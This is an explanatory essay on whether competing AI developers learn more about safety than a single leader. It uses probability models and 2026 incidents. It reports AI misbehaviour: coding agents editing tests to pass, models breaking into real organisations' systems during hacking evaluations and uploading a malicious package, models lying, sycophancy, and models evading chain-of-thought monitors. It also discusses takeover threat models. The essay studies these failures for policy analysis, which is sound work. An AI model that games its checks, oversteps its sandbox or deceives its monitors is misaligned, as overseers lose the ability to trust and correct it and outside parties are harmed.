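# Whether many competing AI developers generate more safety learning than one leader

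## What is being compared

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable AI systems and compete hard with one another. Their systems sometimes fail in ways the developers did not foresee, and each failure can teach someone how to prevent a worse one. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a field of competing developers learns these lessons faster than one with a single developer far ahead. The argument for many developers is that they run into failures at the same time and can learn from each other's.

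Nearly all of these systems are large language models. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous quantity of text and other data until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. Pre-training gives the model most of its general knowledge, which is stored in a very long list of numbers called weights. Further training, or fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and finish tasks. The developer then deploys the model for customers to use. Many customers now run models as agents, which work towards a given goal over many steps, running programs and sending messages with little supervision.

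### The terms

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are clear examples in late 2026. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude is not a frontier developer, because it doesn't train such models itself.

A single leader is a project that can set its own pace, because it is either far ahead of all others or the only one permitted. A company with a three-year lead could stop for a month to track down a fault and still be first. A company only three weeks ahead would fall to second place if it did the same, so it does not count as a single leader, even if it tops every ranking.

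Safety learning means knowledge of how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures, provided it can change what a developer does. Suppose a company's coding agent cannot get a program to pass a test, so it edits the test instead. This leads to safety learning if engineers trace the behavior to how they rewarded the agent in training and can still change the reward, but not if the evidence stays in a log that nobody reads.

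A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of a larger danger. An example would be an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server, where its operators find the copy the same afternoon. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent trying to erase a hospital's patient records and failing because its password had expired. Some events are both. However, an agent that does real but limited damage may be a warning shot but is not a near miss, and a near miss that leaves no trace is not a warning shot because nobody learns of it. The break-ins of 2026, when models under test got into real companies' computers, were warning shots on most readings.

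Gradual progress is growth in AI capability slow and steady enough that faults appear in weaker systems before much stronger ones exist. The agent that edits its tests is an example of such a fault. If agents with the same habit are running a bank's payment systems three years later, people have had three years to notice and fix it. If the interval is three weeks, the fault was visible early, but hardly anyone had time to learn from it. How slow progress must be to count as gradual therefore depends on how quickly people can learn.

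### The field in December 2026

Two companies were in front at the start of December, with a third close behind. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a bulletin from a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 18 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 61 points. The ranking uses an index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The margins are thin. A day earlier, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) had put GPT-6.2 Astra just above two older models, one from Google at 60 and one from Anthropic at 59.

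Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index, found similarly close scores. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI responded within a week, and Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were tied at 174 by the end of the month.

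Who is first also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in late October, no model led on all nine parts. Claude models led on four, and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led on the other five. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

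Developers' positions also change quickly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the flagship its chief executive had promised for June had still not appeared. Eleven weeks later, Google ranked third. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the new model as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost, which was plausible given its scores.

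Open-weight models trail these companies' models. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, but others publish them, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter the model. This matters for learning from failure because, after publishing the weights, a developer cannot recall a faulty model and mostly cannot see how people use it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps are roughly in line with earlier ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release,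 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

Other measures show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the top open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills, though that comparison predates the release of Kimi's weights. In late October, Artificial Analysis's index placed Kimi 12 points behind the leader. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index, and some of the widening must come from the change of tests.

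All of these numbers describe models that the public can use. Developers have their models for some time before releasing them, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before everyone else. The true gap between two developers could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

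Google's Neon was its fourth new model in seven weeks. The fullest count, *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of January and 22 September, together one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in the same period. Customers switch models almost as quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, which hosts web applications, showing that a model had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. At that pace, a fault that takes ten weeks to surface appears after many customers have left the model, and what matters by then is whether its successor has the same fault.

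The field had no single leader in December 2026. The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. A strict definition gives three. Including developers within six months of the best public model adds Moonshot and Amazon, and arguably several others. In practice, the question is more often whether a third, fifth or tenth developer adds anything that the earlier ones did not, and seldom how one developer compares with twenty.

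### What "one leader" could mean

The phrase "one leader" covers arrangements that have little in common. One is a private company with a long lead, which still has to satisfy customers and whose weaker rivals can buy its product and examine it closely. Another is a national project, formed when a government merges its country's developers or takes over their work. Such a project might have few outside users and keep much of its work secret. A third is an international project in which several governments share control, and presumably each would want its own people monitoring the work.

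The national version has had the most careful treatment. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should pool their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. They describe three ways a single project might come about, and doubt that any of them is inevitable.

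Training could grow so expensive that only a single project could pay for it. They reply that rising costs point to fewer projects, which need not mean one. As long as the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The leader could also pull far ahead of its rivals once AI does the research that produces better AI, because the company with the best AI would improve fastest. They think rules could cap this lead. For example, a government might require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Finally, a government might merge the developers for national security, but it could also get what it wants through contracts and partnerships, as it does with weapons makers.

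They use "centralised" narrowly, to mean that one project does all the pre-training, and this definition is worth keeping. Several projects under regulation, even strict regulation, do not count as centralised. In one design they mention, a single project does the pre-training and safety testing, and many private companies fine-tune the resulting models and sell access to them. This counts as centralised, although customers could buy from many companies. Another design does not count, because several developers each train their own models, though they need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The distinction becomes less clear if the approving body is strict enough, because a body that decides who trains what, and when, is close to being the only decision-maker even if several projects formally exist.

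The definition matters for safety learning because fifty companies that fine-tune and sell one project's model would all be working with the same underlying model. Their fifty sets of customers would create more chances to spot a fault, but any flaw from pre-training would be in every copy, and there would be no differently trained model to compare it with.

A merged Western project is also hard to call a single leader, because it would still have Chinese rivals. Going by public scores, the nearest was about three months behind in December 2026. Forethought adds that a merger might push China to merge and speed up too, so that the lead stays the same or shrinks. Pooled computing power could instead lengthen the lead. A project with a three-month lead and a determined pursuer has limited freedom to set its own pace. Of the three arrangements, an international project that includes China comes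 closest to the definition, but it also seems the hardest to get anyone to agree to.

### How a failure becomes a lesson

There are five stages from something going wrong to somebody doing things differently: failure, detection, disclosure, diagnosis and uptake. Suppose a retailer tells its customer-service agent to reduce the number of unresolved complaints, and the failure is that the agent starts deleting them. Detection happens when a clerk notices that the mail server received 900 complaints last month but the agent's list has 400. If the clerk doesn't notice, the retailer takes the falling number as good news.

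Disclosure means telling competitors, regulators or the public about a failure and its causes. In this case the retailer tells the developer of the model, and the developer then either publishes an account or fixes the problem quietly. Diagnosis means finding out why the failure happened. Perhaps the developer's training rewarded the agent for short lists without checking how it shortened them, or perhaps the retailer's instructions were careless. These causes need different remedies. Uptake means changing a practice because of a lesson from one's own failure or someone else's. Here the developer changes its training, and a rival that has read the account searches its own agents' records for missing complaints.

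A developer may diagnose a problem before disclosing it, which improves the account but delays it. If it discloses early, outsiders can help with the diagnosis, but they may have little information.

Developers learn nothing from a failure nobody notices, and if someone notices a failure but keeps quiet about it, at most the developer it happened to learns from it. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of learning. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four stages after a failure lets through half of what reaches it. Out of 16 failures, one changes what some other developer does. Doubling the number of developers and failures would raise that to two, as would keeping the same 16 failures and disclosing every one that is detected.

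Each stage also takes time. The learning lag is the time from a failure until others can act on the lessons from it. Whether progress counts as gradual depends on how this lag compares with the speed of development. At their 2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would release nine or ten new flagship models during a six-month lag.

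## The argument that many developers learn more, and the main objection

The argument for many developers has no single author. Several people supplied parts of it while defending other things, such as a forecast or a company's release policy. Put together, the parts run like this:

1. AI progress is gradual, so weaker systems show their faults before much stronger ones exist. (Empirical)
2. Many faults come to light only when people use the systems, because theory and in-house tests miss them. (Empirical)
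3. Several developers working in parallel run into more failures, and more varied ones, than a single leader would. (Empirical)
4. Much of what one developer learns reaches the others. (Empirical)
5. Developers act on what they learn before much stronger systems arrive. (Empirical)
6. So several developers gain more safety learning than a single leader. (Conclusion from 1 to 5)
7. The failures along the way do limited damage, and people are still around to learn from them. (Empirical)
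8. The extra learning is worth the extra danger that competition brings. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable)
9. So several developers are safer than a single leader. (Conclusion from 6 to 8)

The main objection is that several developers may learn more without being safer. Most of the premises can be tested. The premise that failures do limited damage is harder to test, because the decisive evidence against it would be a catastrophe.

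### Gradual progress

The premise about gradual progress comes largely from Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) addresses an old dispute about whether AGI will come as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration. Christiano expected the acceleration, mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. An AI that can make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% in a year should therefore come before one that can double it. Christiano guessed that the gap between the two would be years, rather than months or decades.

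This forecast is about speed and bears only indirectly on how many developers there should be. A single leader could also build a series of ever stronger models. The forecast matters because developers learn little from early failures if the next system is nothing like the last.

So far, models have mostly improved in small steps, as Christiano expected. But releases in 2026 come fast enough that several steps can pass before developers learn the safety lessons of the first.

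Some faults may also never appear in weaker systems. Some alignment researchers worry about a model that has aims its developers did not intend and behaves well until it has a real chance to pursue them. If many copies of such a model acted against their operators at the same time, the first visible failure could be one that nobody recovers from. Belief in gradual progress could increase this risk, because a company that had seen no smaller failures beforehand might take that as evidence that its new model was safe to release.

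### Learning by releasing

The best-known case for learning through use is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. OpenAI wanted to release increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It called for a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration because, it said, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A gradual transition would also give the public and lawmakers time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low.

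The history of language models gives this argument some support. Few of the people who worried about AI in 2015 had anything like ChatGPT in mind, and much of their research did not obviously apply to it. Developers learned to make such models reasonably well behaved through trial and error on earlier ones.

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the harms of releasing models could at some point outweigh the benefits, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms.

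OpenAI restated its case in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, so it had treated weak systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models helps safety.

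Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought a new OpenAI post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious worry for the argument that many developers learn more, because such evidence usually comes from a failure that has already happened. Each additional developer with the same rule would be another company waiting for a failure before it holds back a model.

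In the 2025 post, OpenAI also cautioned that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for future systems. This matters more for a field of rivals than for one company, because a competitor may have trained its model differently, which makes its lessons less certain to apply. But if every developer trained in the same way, there would be less variety to learn from.

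None of this requires more than one developer. A single leader with a billion users could release its models in steps and learn from each release. OpenAI's 2023 plan leaned towards fewer competing developers in the late stages of development. OpenAI expected that developers would need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, and it cited a clause in its charter about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them at that stage.

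*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, comes closer to an argument about developers. It argues that one organisation typically devotes fewer resources to red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) than a whole field would, and so is easier for a deceptive AI to fool. That is plausible, but the essay's evidence is that the public often finds problems that a company's own testers and contractors missed. This again shows the value of many users, whom a single leader could also have. The essay also acknowledges the dangers of multipolar AI, including the spread of AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons and races that nobody can leave unilaterally.

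### Rivals as inspectors

Competitors have the expertise to scrutinise a rival's claims, which ordinary users mostly lack, and they gain customers if the claims turn out to be false. Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project, by Hadshar and Davidson, lists scrutiny of competitors' systems as one way competition can raise standards. Another is that companies publish technical safety work to look more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products, so far as customers want them and can recognise them. Under a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

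These are reasons to expect developers to share some of what they learn, but unevenly. A company that publishes to look responsible has a motive to report the faults it has fixed and leave out those it hasn't. Its rivals have a motive to report the unfixed faults, but they can usually examine only the finished product, not the training that caused them.

Hadshar and Davidson did not claim to know whether this race to the top outweighs the race to the bottom. They called their note rough and their overall answer very unclear. Their best guess was that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, with the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. Safety learning made having several projects look less bad to them, but it was not the deciding factor.

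A reader of the note objected to comparisons of this sort because the risks depend mostly on how capable AI has become, and much less on the date. A fair comparison would therefore compare one project with several at the same level of capability, even if they reach it in different years. The same applies to safety learning. Five developers may well see more failures per month than one, but if they also advance AI faster, they could still reach a dangerous level of capability having learned less.

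### One bad draw

When Hadshar and Davidson posted their note on an online forum, a commenter said they had missed an important argument. The commenter adapted an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may hold one capable of destroying civilisation. In the commenter's version, each project that builds AGI draws a ball, which is either an aligned AI or a misaligned one that pursues aims people did not intend. If a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic, people should draw as few balls as possible.

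Racing makes this worse, because hurried projects are more likely to go badly wrong. But the objection holds even without racing, because a dozen patient and careful projects would still create a dozen chances for something to go badly wrong, and nobody would be in a position to halt them all. The commenter saw the same weakness in security, since a thief who wants a powerful model needs to break into only one of the companies that have one.

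The objection depends on attack being easier than defence. The commenter expected that if one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. In that case, an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would give little protection. The commenter's examples of mass shootings and the assassination of American presidents are weak support, because they show only that determined attackers often manage to kill a few people. Engineered pandemics are a more relevant example. The commenter granted that killing everyone would be hard with present technology, but thought that an AI might not need to, because it could take control by extortion.

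The commenter wanted a tightly controlled process that inspects each ball before anyone draws another. Any aligned AIs that came out would work on alignment research, which would improve the odds on the next draw. This plan is also meant to produce safety learning, but all of it happens inside one project, between draws.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She did not find it obvious that the extra attempts are bad on balance, at least when going from one project to two or three. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about misaligned AIs in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones.

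Davidson went further. The urn argument holds that one bad apple spoils the bunch, but perhaps one good apple saves it. He named three things that a single responsible developer could do to change everyone's prospects:

- find a solution to alignment that keeps working as AI grows more capable, and share it
- produce compelling experimental evidence that standard training leads to misaligned, power-seeking AI by default
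- work out and share practices for developing stronger models that are both safe and commercially viable

The commenter estimated a 75% chance that a shared alignment solution would meaningfully change catastrophic risk if it happened, compared with 30% for the evidence and 20% for the practices. But sharing a solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and the commenter had become less hopeful over the previous year that companies would do this. Companies were publishing safety research, but mostly kinds without direct use in products, such as studies of what goes on inside a model. Giving away commercially useful secrets would reverse their whole strategy, and the commenter didn't want the future to depend on it.

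The commenter asked what experimental evidence would lead to. A government might stop the other companies, but the commenter said that would also be a form of centralisation. Davidson replied that the note used "centralisation" more narrowly. Or the leaders of every major project might be persuaded to hold back, which would gain one to three years before other developers caught up. On safe practices, the commenter saw pressure on companies to publish a policy, but little pressure to publish a good one.

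Davidson thought the commenter underrated the importance of evidence. He said there was basically no empirical evidence at the time that power-seeking emerges by default. He expected that strong evidence would lead every project to check for it, and that researchers could then experiment to find its causes. He believed that closing four of the top five companies at random would make finding such evidence meaningfully less likely. This is the exchange's most direct argument that having many developers produces more safety learning, but it is a judgement about the companies of the time, and Davidson gave no figures for it.

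He conceded that companies might keep a solution to alignment secret. But a company with an aligned AGI could still use it to test whether other AIs were aligned, or win customers by proving that its own was. He would also expect better odds with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with one project that has a 2/5 chance of solving it.

That comparison doesn't settle which option is better, because the answer depends on whether good AIs can contain bad ones, which the two of them already disagreed about. If one successful project can protect everyone from the failed ones, then five projects with two successes are safe, while a lone project is safe only 40% of the time. But if any failed project causes a catastrophe, the three failures among the five make disaster certain, and the lone project's 40% chance of safety is better.

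The two successes in the comparison are also not guaranteed. If all five projects rely on the same method, they may succeed or fail together, and the extra four then add little. The comparison also holds each project's chance of success fixed as rivals are added, though racing would presumably lower it.

Davidson expected the good apple to win by a large margin at the capability levels of late 2024 and for the next few years. He thought the balance could easily reverse once AI became superhuman, because a single system might design weapons capable of ending the world. On this view, the value of having many developers is temporary, and the two sides disagree partly about when it ends.

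### Changes of mind since 2025

The two also disagreed about whether customers would pay for alignment. The commenter doubted that they would pay much more than the small premium shoppers pay for ethically labelled goods. The commenter also argued that the technical case for one AI being aligned and another not would be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, perhaps none, could check it. Davidson replied that alignment, unlike an ethical label, makes the product better for the buyer, and that most people could rely on a regulator or a government testing institute to check it.

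The commenter returned to the subject in 2025, after OpenAI had released a reasoning model called o3. They had seen several companies release models that blatantly lied, and had seen customers complain but keep using them. The commenter had also switched to the more capable models despite the lying. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, so companies did respond to complaints about everyday annoyances. But a seriously misaligned model might behave well in everyday use, giving customers nothing to complain about. The commenter called this a small to medium update against relying on consumer pressure.

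Davidson agreed but considered this only a small point against having several companies, because a government-led project would by default not do much better. He added that customers might start to care if researchers caught models carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now also thought two were probably better than six.

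The two sides are therefore much closer than "one good apple" and "one bad apple" suggest. Davidson's two projects would allow one comparison and one rival inspector, with few draws from the urn. Even on the strictest count, the West had three frontier developers by December 2026.

OpenAI's position has also changed, and not all in one direction. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company urged frontier developers to share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and ways to reduce racing. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, called a broad distribution of power the safer future. They also wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape, and wanted an international organisation able to slow frontier development when needed.

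By September OpenAI's chief scientist was blunter, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Part of the reason is that OpenAI's main way of watching for misbehaviour is becoming less reliable. It relies largely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working the model writes out before it answers, but newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can reason more without writing it down. If developers can no longer tell whether or why a model misbehaved, they won't necessarily learn more from more failures.

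Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a circularity in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns, but he thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was to defend against the dangers of other AI. More developers presumably mean more AI to defend against, which gives each developer more reason to hurry.

Altman still held to the older argument in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several companies. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet relaying a *New York Times* report, quoted him as treating the break-ins as lessons and saying that the only known way to make AI safe is contact with reality. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credited commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration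 of power, but not with safety learning.

The same document proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Pachocki had already asked for stricter standards that developers must meet before they continue, and that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Hadshar and Davidson's definition would not count such a regime as centralised, but the commenter would, because someone could then stop the next draw.

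## How the number of developers affects how many failures are seen

The case for many developers depends on their encountering more failures together than a single leader would. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how many more, and shows which factors affect that number.

Suppose AI agents have a flaw that sometimes makes them delete records they cannot reconcile. Let p be the chance that this flaw causes at least one failure at a given developer within a year. The developer then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year without one. If the developers are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n of them escape is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them has the failure is what remains:

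1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, a single developer has a 10% chance of running into the failure, and the chance that at least one of five developers does is 41%. Each additional developer adds a little less than the one before, because another developer is more likely to have had the failure already. The second developer adds 9 percentage points, the fifth 6.6 and the tenth 3.9.

The gain also depends on how common the failure is. If one developer has a 50% chance of seeing a failure, having five would raise the chance that at least one sees it to 97%, but a 1% chance would rise to only 5%. The gain in percentage points is largest when each developer has about a one-in-three chance, which five developers raise to 87%. Extra developers therefore help most with moderately common failures. Five developers would probably still miss a very rare failure, and some of the most dangerous failures may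 be very rare.

These figures apply when every developer is equally likely to see a failure. In practice, a tenth developer may have few customers and so few chances to see anything go wrong. If the leader has a 10% chance of seeing a failure and nine small rivals have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 18%, compared with 65% for ten developers with a 10% chance each.

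### Failures with a common cause

It is optimistic to assume that developers fail independently, since those that share methods, suppliers or beliefs may all fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and worry about it most in systems with backups, because spare pumps are little use if one bad batch of seals stops them all.

The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes in a handbook for its risk analysts. The model splits a component's chance of failure into two parts. A share b (the handbook uses the Greek letter beta) comes from causes that make every component in the group fail together. The rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. Applied to developers, the chance that at least one of them has the failure becomes:

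1 − (1 − bp)(1 − (1 − b)p)^n

Here 1 − bp is the chance that the common cause does not occur, and (1 − (1 − b)p)^n is the chance that no developer has a failure of its own. With five developers and a p of 10%, as before, the chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 26.5% if half of the risk is common to all of them. If all of the risk is common, the chance is 10%, the same as with one developer.

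The model is crude because it covers only the failure of one component or of the whole group. The NRC notes that plant operators typically use finer models, but that this one can still help where information about common causes is scarce. Such information is scarce for AI, and any value of b is a guess.

The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. It mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which were different machines with a similar part.

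Something similar happened to AI developers in 2026. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations during security tests with the same company, Irregular. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reported that Google later confirmed its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during testing by Irregular.

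Four developers had failures, but one would have been enough to discover the fault behind them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same underlying issue as the first. The made-up company in a test turned out to share its name with a real website, and because the tests had a working internet connection, some models attacked the real site.

The repeated failures showed how different models behave in a similar situation. One Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped. But both came from Anthropic, so a single leading developer could have made the same comparison by testing several of its own models.

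### The number of developers and the amount of use

Some failures are so rare that they appear only after a great many runs. Suppose a failure happens at a rate of r per run, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs all go well is (1 − r)^N, which for a small r is very close to e^(−rN). The chance of at least one failure is therefore about

1 − e^(−rN)

The number of developers does not appear in this formula. If five developers each do a fifth of the runs, each has a chance of e^(−rN/5) of seeing no failure, and the product of the five chances is e^(−rN). If each developer has a 10% chance of seeing a failure, the chance that at least one of the five sees one is 41%. A single developer with as much use as all five combined would also have a 41% chance, provided its model had the same flaw and its customers used it in the same ways.

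The amount of use varies enormously between testing and release. Tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They also drop the assumption that every run carries the same risk. In their version, each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

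1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues measured how quickly the highest probabilities grew as they added queries, and extended the trend. In one set of misuse experiments, they generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

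A leader could use such forecasts to learn about rare failures before releasing a model, which weakens the case for learning through volume. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble those real users will send, so it can reveal little about uses that no tester thought of.

### A worked example

In Anthropic's security tests, models were told to break into a mock company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's first review of these tests in 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet ended with a model inside a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500.

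If every run carried that risk, 10,000 runs would give an rN of about 0.43, which means a 35% chance of at least one break-in. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs.

However, four of the six bad runs came from a single task and affected the same organisation, so they are closer to one failure seen four times. Counting three incidents instead of six bad runs gives a rate of one in 47,000 runs, and the chance of seeing at least one incident in 10,000 runs falls to 19%.

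Even this treats the runs as more alike than they were. Suppose Anthropic ran the task 40 times, so that one run in ten went wrong. Ten runs of that task would have had a 65% chance of exposing the problem, but a million runs of tasks that didn't name a real company would have had no chance. The variety of situations matters as well as the number of runs, and one developer with a narrow set of tests could do many runs without learning much.

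The rate also depends on which runs one counts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven bad runs, and then searched about 481 million records. Most of the new records had little to do with the original tests, and included training runs and evaluations of other skills. The search found no other cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the first estimate. Both figures are correct, but the first better indicates what happens when a developer asks a model to hack something.

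### What extra developers add beyond volume

Using a single leader's model can reveal only the flaws in that model, however widely it is used. Rivals with different models can reveal other flaws, and may show the leader a mistake before it makes the same one. This benefit depends on how different the rivals are.

Rivals may also increase total use. A leader in no hurry could restrict its best model to a few selected customers, while competitors have reasons to cut prices and release early. In the worked example, increasing the runs from 10,000 to 50,000 would raise the chance of at least one break-in from 35% to 88%, if the runs were independent. But the extra lessons would come from extra break-ins, and a leader who thought the lessons were worth the break-ins could release sooner. If the newcomers only take customers from the leader, total use stays the same and there is no such gain.

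With more developers, more people are also looking for failures. This could be the most valuable benefit of competition, because developers often do not notice when something has gone wrong.

### The chance that someone notices

The formulas so far count failures that happen. To count the ones that somebody sees, let d be the chance that a developer notices a failure of its own. For independent developers, the chance that at least one has the failure and notices it is

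1 − (1 − dp)^n

With p at 10% and d at 20%, this chance is 9.6% for five developers. A single developer that noticed every failure would have a 10% chance, so one leader with excellent monitoring could see as much as five inattentive rivals.

Poor detection also makes similar developers more useful than the beta-factor model suggests. When a common cause affects five developers at once, each has its own chance to notice. If d is 20%, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The table shows the chance that somebody sees the failure, with p at 10% throughout.

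| Chance of noticing (d) | One developer | Five, all risk common | Five, half common | Five, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 26.5% | 41% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.7% | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 2% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

Four identical rivals add nothing to what the first developer sees if developers notice all their failures. But if each developer notices only a fifth of its failures, the four rivals more than triple the chance that somebody sees the problem. Replacing them with completely independent rivals adds only another three percentage points. So the argument for many developers does not depend entirely on their being different from one another.

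Having more developers reveals more failures only if they notice failures independently, which is doubtful if they all monitor their models in the same way. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as happening in a simulation. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Five developers that all relied on chain-of-thought monitors might miss the same failure.

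The break-ins also show that d depends on effort. The earliest happened in January 2026, and for months neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of them. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI, and by the next day it had identified three incidents.

That first search caught six of the seven bad runs now known, none of which had been detected before July. It missed an incident from January because it left out a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that incident only in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

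A real attack is hard to spot during a hacking test, partly because existing monitoring tools also flag most of what the model is supposed to do. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

Someone may also notice the harm without realising that AI caused it. In one of the break-ins, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Only Anthropic's own review connected the package with an AI model under test.

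### Who finds failures

Outside testers find some failures that developers miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after testing Claude Mythos 5. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

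Governments can add outside testers without adding competitors, which complicates the case for more developers. A single leader that let in three independent institutes would have four parties looking for failures, including itself. But it might not let them in, or might show them less than a company with rivals would have to.

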